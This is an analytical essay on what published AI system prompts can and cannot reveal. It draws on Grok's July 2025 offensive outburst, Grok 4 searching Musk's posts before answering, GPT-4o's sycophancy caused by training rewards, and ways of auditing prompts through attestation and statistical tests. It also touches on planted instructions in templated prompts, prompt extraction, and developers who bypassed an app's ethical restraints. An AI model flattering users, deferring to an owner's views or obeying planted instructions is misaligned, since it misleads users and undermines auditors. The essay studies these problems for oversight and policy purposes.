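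The text removed in the first deletion appears not to have been the root of the problem, although Willison's best guess had been that the two early-July instructions were. Late on Friday 11 July, xAI gave another explanation. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". xAI said the update was independent of the underlying model and had been active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that "deprecated code" had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts".

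xAI said it had removed parts of the bot's instructions one after another to find the ones responsible. It identified three, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two asked the bot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. Willison checked the repository's history and found that the line about offending people had never appeared there.

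A code update apparently put old instructions into the bot's prompt, so the July outburst can correctly be attributed to either the code or the prompt. Neumann and colleagues attribute it to "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt, but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

xAI's explanation may still be incomplete. Only xAI had the exact model and the exact prompt, so nobody else could repeat its experiments, and it suited the company to find that the model wasn't at fault. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the three lines could have triggered the outburst only because xAI had trained the model in a way that left it open to them.

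A careful reader of the repository on 7 July might well have predicted that the line about politically incorrect claims would cause trouble. Trouble did follow, but according to xAI, that line was not the cause.

### Searches that no published line asked for

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the outburst. When a user asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, the model searched X for Musk's own posts on the conflict. The Decoder reports similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when the question was about the best type of mango. The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk.

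xAI's explanation, as quoted by Willison (2025), was that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. The prompt contained some of the ingredients for this behaviour. It named xAI as Grok's maker and told the model that it could search posts on X. Hardly anyone would have predicted the result from those two facts.

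The explanation is plausible, because Grok's visible logs showed the searches and some of the reasoning behind them. But the X bot had just spent 16 hours running on lines that xAI hadn't published, so a reader couldn't rule out another hidden instruction. If there was none, Grok's deference to Musk must have come from training, and xAI has disclosed little about that. xAI responded with the 15 July line in the table above and, according to The Decoder, also intended to correct the behaviour in the model. People reading the prompt could learn about the behaviour only after xAI added a rule to stop it.

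### What a published prompt can leave out

A company can publish its whole prompt without knowing everything the model receives. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's interface for developers, with no system prompt. The model gave the right date, so OpenAI must have supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden text rather than replacing it. Another user extracted what seems to be the rest of that text, which sets the default level of detail to 3 out of 10. If the refund shop built its assistant on GPT-5, its published rules would leave out this hidden text, which the manager had never seen.

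Tool descriptions can be longer than the prompt itself, as with the two leaked copies of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt that Lin and colleagues compared. Software also adds text during a conversation. For example, Codex can insert another prompt at the end of a turn to keep the model working towards a goal.

Other text depends on the user. xAI's GitHub page lists the Grok prompts as Jinja files, which are templates with gaps for software to fill. In 2024, the filled-in prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. The security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out that an attacker could use this to plant an instruction that applied only to people with a certain name or in a certain country. Two users could then read the same template and get different answers.

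The model also reads material that no company wrote. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral joke about the July outburst and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had to add a rule telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

Training is the hardest omission for a reader to deal with, because there is no missing text to ask for. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. During part of training, a model writes replies and receives scores, known as reward signals, that make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down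 ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who compared versions of ChatGPT's prompt that weekend could have found this edit, but not what caused the problem. OpenAI's published intentions would also have misled them, because its *Model Spec* explicitly discourages sycophancy.

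Behavioural audits didn't catch the problem either. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time and released the update. OpenAI also found that saved memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory differs from user to user, so no public document could contain it.

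### What the companies publish

Anthropic's archive of Claude prompts goes back to July 2024, and the company was still adding to it in September 2026. The archive doesn't cover every product. In October 2025, Willison had to intercept Claude Code's prompt to read it.

In April 2026, he described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. That seems to conflict with the existence of xAI's public repository, unless he considers xAI too small or its files too unreliable to count. In July 2025, he had complained that xAI updated the repository by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically with every deployment.

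OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex and the *Model Spec*, but not ChatGPT's prompts, which people extract by asking ChatGPT for them. When ChatGPT gained a study mode in July 2025, Willison asked for its prompt in several ways and got the same text each time, which is fairly good evidence that the text is real. But extraction can return the wrong prompt. A user of xAI's Grok 4 Heavy obtained what looked like its prompt, but the model may have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt on the web.

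### Ways to prove which prompt is running

A company that wants readers to believe its published prompt can offer several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Which texts the company posted | Whether they ran |
| Signed record of a request and reply | That the signer vouches for the record | Whether the signer left something out |
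| Hardware attestation | Which program ran | Whatever the program loads or calls from outside |
| Statistical test | That two systems probably differ | Which part differs |
| Proof of the model | Which model produced a reply | The prompt, unless the proof covers it |

A version history takes the least effort of these, and it makes quiet edits easier to notice. But anyone can set the dates in one. Willison turned Anthropic's archive into a browsable history by openly giving each version a "fake" date to match its release. Automatic publication would be stronger evidence, provided that it captured the finished text sent to the model. If xAI had automatically published only its template files, the lines that other code added in July might still have been missing.

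Signed records could at least stop a company from changing its story later. *AEX* (2026) proposes that services attach a digital signature to each request and its output. The records distinguish tampering from changes the parties have accepted, such as an intermediary adding an instruction with permission. This would help a shop that reaches a model through a reseller. But a signature only shows who made a statement and whether anyone has altered it since, so a company can still sign a false one.

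#### Attestation

Hardware attestation relies less on the company's word. The company runs its program in an enclave, a part of the computer that even the machine's operator can't read or modify. The hardware or cloud platform calculates a fingerprint of the program, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs a document that contains this fingerprint, m, and a second one that covers the user's request x and the reply r:

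d = Hash(x, r)

The user computes the expected value of m from the program's public source code and d from the conversation. If both match and the signature is valid, that program produced that reply.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents. They altered the program 10 times and the reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. Responses took 34% longer on average, and the rented machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one.

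Jin and colleagues' system proves that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content, was running. It deliberately keeps the agent's system prompt private, so a user who receives a valid proof learns nothing about the prompt. The proof also doesn't show that the reply is safe. One of the filters they used detected only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and they warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

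A company could adapt the design by publishing its prompt and including it in the fingerprint. That would prove that the attested program contained the published text. But the agents in this experiment sent their requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, so anything OpenAI added would be outside the enclave. For the proof to cover the whole prompt stack, the model would have to run inside an enclave too.

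*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that attestation establishes which code is running, not whether that code is benign, so somebody also has to audit the source and confirm that it produces the running program. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence is only as trustworthy as the hardware, its manufacturer and the list of approved fingerprints.

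#### Statistical tests

An outsider can test a prompt without the company's help. Kröger and Barkett use a method called Prompt Detective, which Levin and others proposed in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). The auditor asks two systems the same questions several times each. Software turns every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists for each system to give μ₁ and μ₂. The test measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction:

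s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

To find out whether a low s could be due to chance, the software shuffles the replies to each question between the two systems and recalculates s many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an s as low as the original, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4's published prompt and a version they had edited to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test detected the edit in all 37 comparisons that included it and gave no false alarms in the 13 that didn't. But all 37 used the same edit, so they are little evidence of whether the test would detect subtler ones.

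The test is better at detecting a difference than at confirming a match. If it finds no difference, the result is "insufficient evidence", which may only mean that the auditor asked too few questions or the wrong ones. A detected difference may have a trivial cause, such as a spelling mistake in the prompt. To check a published prompt, the auditor also needs a trustworthy copy of the same model to run it on. If she accesses that copy through an interface that adds hidden text, she will be testing the published prompt plus that text.

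A changed prompt can also look like a changed model. A positive result from the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) could mean an altered prompt, further training, lower numerical precision or a different model, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt in *AgentProv*, that test wrongly indicated a different model in 53% of cases, and another text-based test did so in 67%.

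Their own method examines which tools a model picks. The model faces 20 situations, 50 times each, in which it has to choose between tools that do the same job, such as three calendars with different names. The pattern of choices distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in their main experiment, and a changed system prompt caused a false alarm in 7% of cases.

This makes the method good at identifying a model and, for the same reason, nearly useless for identifying a prompt. The two kinds of test are more informative together, because if the replies differ but the choice of tools doesn't, the most likely explanation is the same model with a different prompt. Wang and colleagues found such cases among companies that resell access to models, and the services' token counts also suggested added prompts. A token count could reveal roughly how long a hidden prompt is, but not what it contains.

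All these tests depend on the auditor receiving the same service as everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* considers a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model, perhaps depending on their content or on the user's history. A provider could switch prompts in the same way. Tests can also miss brief changes. An auditor who tested the X bot once a week in July 2025 would probably have missed an update that lasted 16 hours.

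#### Proof of the model

Some systems prove mathematically that a provider ran the model it advertised. In Guo, Qu and colleagues' *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones and then demands proofs for them. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each check has only a 1% chance of catching a dishonest reply, about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of catching the provider. The system is designed to detect cheaper models, lower precision and inflated bills. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money or charge more. Their tests don't cover someone who slips a political instruction into a prompt for other reasons.

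A proof can include the prompt if its designers plan for that. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a proof that the checker validates by running the model again, and reports that it detects different models and altered prompts, including alterations only four tokens long. But the checker needs the model and the full text that the provider claims to have used. For a chatbot like Grok, that text can include a user's name, location and conversation. A member of the public could therefore check at most her own conversations, and only if the company gave her the rest of the prompt and access to the model's weights.

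## What do governments assume when they accept a prompt as evidence?

A government buying an assistant can demand documents, run its own tests and withhold payment, whereas a shop's customer can do little if they doubt that the shop has published its assistant's whole prompt. In July 2025, the United States and the European Union each published rules that list the system prompt among the things an official or evaluator might read. Under the American rules, it is one of several optional documents. Under the European code, the people who receive it are also testing the model.

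### The American purchasing rules

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools and forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

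The order mentions the system prompt only in connection with that last exception. It tells the White House budget office to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the word "or", a vendor can comply without disclosing its prompt.

The order accepts disclosure of a prompt as evidence that a vendor is open about ideological judgments. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, describes the provision more broadly, as a way for vendors to demonstrate compliance with the neutrality principle. But if a vendor disclosed a prompt that told its model to favour one party's tax policy, the vendor would be open about that judgment and the model would still not be neutral.

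The order's leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, which the order attributes to the model's training. If that is right, an official who read the system prompt would not have found the cause.

In December 2025, the budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which requires agencies to request four things from every LLM vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. It does not require agencies to request the system prompt.

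Agencies that need more information, perhaps because the public will use the model, can make a second, optional tier of requests. They can ask for the instructions that tell the model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They can also ask a reseller about any prompts or filters it has added, and can request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. One method is to give the model pairs of prompts on political topics, such as the same question about a senator from each party.

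A federal agency can therefore buy a chatbot without seeing its prompt, or ask for the prompt without asking for any bias tests. The compulsory tier provides some evidence of behaviour through users' reports, but Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that these reports usually go to the vendor, which then decides whether to change anything.

Hickok also objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves. She writes that an April 2025 memorandum requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI systems, but the later one on LLMs doesn't mention it. The requirement may still apply, since the LLM memorandum says it complements the earlier one, but a purchasing officer who reads only the LLM memorandum won't find it there.

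### What changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's purchasing, wrote its own contract clause for LLMs in 2026. The June draft expressly prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through system prompts, training data or other configuration methods, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final version, issued on 28 September and effective from 19 October, dropped that prohibition. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

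The final clause also lets the government examine a model's behaviour. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that if a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents or using tools, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps it records.

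These powers are more useful to an auditor than a ban on biased wording would have been, because an official can test an assistant's answers whatever its prompt contains. But the government is allowed to run these tests, not required to. The prompt may become important again in a dispute, because "reasonable efforts" concerns what the contractor tried to do. A contractor whose model gave slanted answers would probably present its prompt to show that it had tried to prevent them.

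GSA's clause applies to GSA's own procurements, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The budget office's memorandum covers agencies more widely and expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

### The European code and other official guidance

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps companies meet their obligations under the AI Act. As Neumann and colleagues describe it, the chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models, those that could pose systemic risks. It calls for a "model specification" that contains the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. The teams that evaluate the model should receive this specification.

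An evaluator can use the specification to decide what to test. If it ranks privacy above helpfulness, for example, she can write requests in which the two conflict. The specification also helps her interpret the results. Without it, she might see the model refuse a question about medicines and not know whether the company wanted the refusal.

| Document | What it asks for | Who examines it | Tests of behaviour |
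|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Transparency, through the prompt or other documents | Left to later guidance | Vendors may offer evaluations instead of the prompt |
| Budget office memorandum | The prompt, if the agency wants it | The agency buying the model | The agency may ask for the vendor's results |
| Final GSA clause | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective | The government as customer | The government may run its own |
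| EU Code | The prompt, as part of a model specification | Evaluation teams | Part of the same evaluation |

Neumann and colleagues searched for official documents that explicitly address system prompts and found only eight relevant ones, including the American and European documents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is trialling LLMs to assess procurement applications, and says it will put the prompts under change controls to keep a record of the method used for each panel. Under the UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, public bodies should document their system prompts and make sure operators understand how a system works in different situations. Singapore's draft testing guide comes closest to addressing whether a prompt works, because it proposes tests of how system prompts affect behaviour such as disclosing data or blocking too much.

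### What 287 papers claim about prompts

To see whether research supports these policies, Neumann and colleagues searched for papers published between 2022 and 2025. They found 923 records, kept 287 papers, and collected each paper's claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. For each claim, they recorded whether instructions were said to help or hinder a particular goal, then sorted the goals into eight categories, such as aligning a model with someone's values, keeping its behaviour stable and making it secure.

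They found claims on both sides in every category. On stability, several papers report that ranking instructions by authority keeps a model's behaviour consistent, but others report that models sometimes follow lower-ranking instructions more reliably than higher-ranking ones. On security, some researchers use prompts to defend a model against attacks, and others show that a particular system prompt can be enough to carry out an attack.

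Neumann and colleagues compare this record with the policies and conclude that governing by prompt rests on two assumptions that don't reliably hold: that officials can infer intent from the text, and that they can predict behaviour from it.

The review collects claims and doesn't combine measurements, so it can't show how often prompts fail. Two papers may also contradict each other only because they tested different models on different tasks. This doesn't matter much for the argument about prediction, because an official usually has one prompt and one model, and she can't rely on the text alone if an instruction's effect depends on details she can't see.

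The review offers less support for the conclusion about intent, because most of the claims it cites concern how prompts affect models, not what readers learn about the prompts' authors. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), who also wrote the review, seem less sceptical in a later article, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*. They accept that system prompts can reveal what developers intend, but object to treating that as evidence of safety. The two positions are compatible if a prompt shows what its author asked for, but may not show why, or what else the author did to steer the model.

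### The compliance illusion

Neumann and colleagues use the term "compliance illusion" for a prompt that appears to satisfy a rule when the system doesn't reliably behave as the prompt describes. A company can meet a disclosure requirement with a carefully written prompt containing the right values, whether or not those values much affect the model's answers.

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. In its prompt, the vendor tells the model to be truthful and nonpartisan and to acknowledge uncertainty, using almost the same words as the executive order. An official compares the two texts and finds nothing missing. The chatbot then gives applicants confident answers about an eligibility rule that the agency's own lawyers consider unclear. The career adviser that Nepal and colleagues studied had a similar problem. Its prompt included an instruction to challenge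 people gently, but the adviser challenged them in about 1% of its turns.

Copying the order's words into a prompt also doesn't settle what they mean. In their August article, Neumann and colleagues ask whether truth-seeking requires a model to give sources, separate fact from opinion, reject false premises or present contested evidence. They also ask whether a neutral prompt should mention sensitive terms or avoid them. Two officials could approve the same sentence with different standards in mind, and the model might not meet either standard.

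An agency following the budget office's memorandum can fall for this illusion if it requests the prompt but no tests. Neumann and colleagues go further and criticise the memorandum for leaving system prompts out of its section on model evaluations. They infer that the office assumes reading the prompt is enough. That seems a little unfair, because the same section lets an agency ask for bias tests of the model's outputs. An agency mainly needs to know whether the assistant gives biased answers. If the answers are fair with the prompt in place, it matters much less whether they would also have been fair without it.

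A more serious gap is that the memorandum doesn't tell agencies to check that the vendor tested the system they are buying. A developer could provide good results for its model without a system prompt, and a reseller could then add a prompt that changes the answers. The prompt and the test results the agency received would both be genuine, but the results would be for a different configuration. An agency could fix this fairly easily by asking which prompt was in place during the tests and repeating a sample of the questions on the finished product.

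The final GSA clause lets officials do that. Whether it prevents the illusion will depend on how often they use this power and whether their questions resemble real users' questions.

The EU Code does better because its evaluators have both the text and the model. If the specification requires the model to refuse a topic and the model discusses it anyway, the evaluators have a good chance of noticing. But the Code deals with the company that makes the model, and Neumann and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the layers that other companies add later. Even if the evaluators found that a model follows its maker's prompt very well, they would learn little about the refund shop that builds on it.

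### Why people still want disclosure

Disclosure can still be useful, and users seem to want it. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues identified the main topics in real system prompts and asked 109 people about them. Participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts, and cared especially that prompts protect privacy and be free from bias. They also wanted meaningful control, but what they considered meaningful depended on the part of the system's behaviour.

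Lin and colleagues cite a survey by Neumann's team in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency and over 70% gave trust as the central reason. This shows some demand, but the sample of 109 people is small, and it is easy to say yes to more transparency in a survey. Users who want a prompt to be public may also be unable to judge it, as the earlier experiments on readers suggest.

The official rules mostly don't give users the prompts they asked for. Under the American memorandum the prompt goes to the agency, and under the EU Code it goes to evaluators. The American rule is odd because the executive order allows a developer to encode an ideological judgment only if the user asks for it or can readily see it. A member of the public who talks to a government chatbot can't see an instruction that only the purchasing department has read.

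#### Confidential review and certificates

Lin and colleagues propose a confidential review, which is a compromise between secrecy and publication. Independent auditors would certify prompts that met standard criteria on matters such as manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. The public could look up which products were certified but wouldn't see the prompts.

This would probably catch instructions like those Lin and colleagues labelled problematic in 34 of the 88 products they studied. An auditor could refuse to certify a product until the company removed a line telling the assistant to deny being an AI, whereas a user can't negotiate with the company over it. Certificates would also suit people who want to know that somebody has checked the assistant but don't want to read 27,000 words themselves.

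Users might take "Certified" on a refund assistant to mean that it treats customers fairly, when the auditors approved only its instructions. The certificate should therefore state which version of the prompt they read, which model it was written for, and whether anyone tested the two together. A certificate that covered only the text could still be useful if its label made this clear.

#### Prompts as evidence against their authors

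A prompt can also be evidence of a developer's intent. Lin and colleagues report that a Shanghai court sent two developers of an AI companion app to prison. The court found that they had rewritten the app's system prompts to get round its ethical restraints. They wanted the app to produce prohibited content at scale for profit.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the ruling that whoever controls the system prompt is legally responsible, which is a broad principle to draw from one criminal case. Their short account omits the court's reasoning and the outcome of any appeal, so anyone who wants to cite the case as law would first need to confirm that the judgment still stands. It is safer to treat the case as an example of how a court can use a prompt.

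In the Shanghai case, the prompt counted against the people who wrote it. Hardly anyone trying to impress an auditor would write an instruction to bypass ethical constraints, so a court has good reason to take such a line seriously. The record of changes may have been even more useful than the text, since it can show that developers chose to remove an existing restraint. The case also included the prohibited content, so the court did not need to predict from the prompt what the app would do.

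Procurement reverses most of these conditions. A vendor hands over its prompt because it wants a contract, and it can easily include a sentence such as "be neutral and truthful." A government that finds an incriminating instruction has learned something important about the vendor, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the vendor's intentions are good.

### Objections and replies

Companies that know what officials look for can write prompts to match. In their August article, Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators could end up certifying intent instead of performance. They also describe a worse case, in which a provider discloses a prompt that meets every expectation but uses further training or hidden code to steer the model differently.

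A false disclosure can be expensive for the vendor. The memorandum tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, which helps them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses its contract for noncompliance also pays the costs of decommissioning the model, although FedScoop reports that the final GSA clause caps these at 25% of the affected order. A disclosed prompt is therefore partly a promise that the government can enforce. Penalties help less when a vendor honestly discloses a prompt that doesn't work, because only tests will show that the prompt fails.

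Some companies regard their prompts as trade secrets. Both the order and the memorandum direct officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A vendor could argue that its prompt is also sensitive technical data. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Disclosure could lose most of its value if companies could decide what such an exemption covered.

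Confidential review answers this objection fairly well, since an auditor can read a prompt without passing it to competitors. It also helps with the related security worry. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can serve legitimate purposes, such as making it harder for users to find and get round safety measures. For example, if the refund shop published its £100 limit, a thief could claim £99 to stay under it.

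But secrecy gives limited protection. The papers in the FAccT review report consistently high success at extracting system prompts from many models, so a competitor or thief may be able to read the text anyway, while ordinary users and officials can't. The shop should protect its money with payment software and checks on repeated claims, which still work after the limit becomes known. It could then publish the rules on honesty and customers' rights, and show the fraud thresholds only to an auditor. Someone would have to check that the confidential part contained nothing embarrassing.

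The hardest objection to answer is that disclosed copies of a prompt go out of date. xAI changed Grok's published instructions several times in one week, so a certificate issued on Monday would no longer have matched the prompt by Friday. Neumann and colleagues criticise both the American and European rules for treating prompts as fixed. They find nothing in the EU Code that requires version records or a new evaluation when a prompt changes.

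The American rules deal with this a little better than that criticism suggests. Under a footnote in Vought's memorandum, agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components to a model. The new GSA clause requires notice of model changes, as The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether one new sentence in a system prompt would always count as such a change. A contractor that builds on another company's model may also depend on that company to tell it about changes.

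Neumann and colleagues recommend a log that records each version of the prompt, the reason for the change, the settings in which it runs and who approved it. They also want developers to repeat their tests after every update, in different contexts and languages, and to check that the model hasn't started refusing safe requests.

A full outside audit after every edit would be too slow for a company that changes its prompt several times a week. Automatic tests would be quicker, and the company could call in an auditor when those tests failed or when an edit touched a sensitive subject such as politics or personal data. The company would still need a rule for deciding which edits count as sensitive. For example, it might easily have classed the line about dry humour that xAI deleted after Grok's offensive posts in July 2025 as a matter of style.
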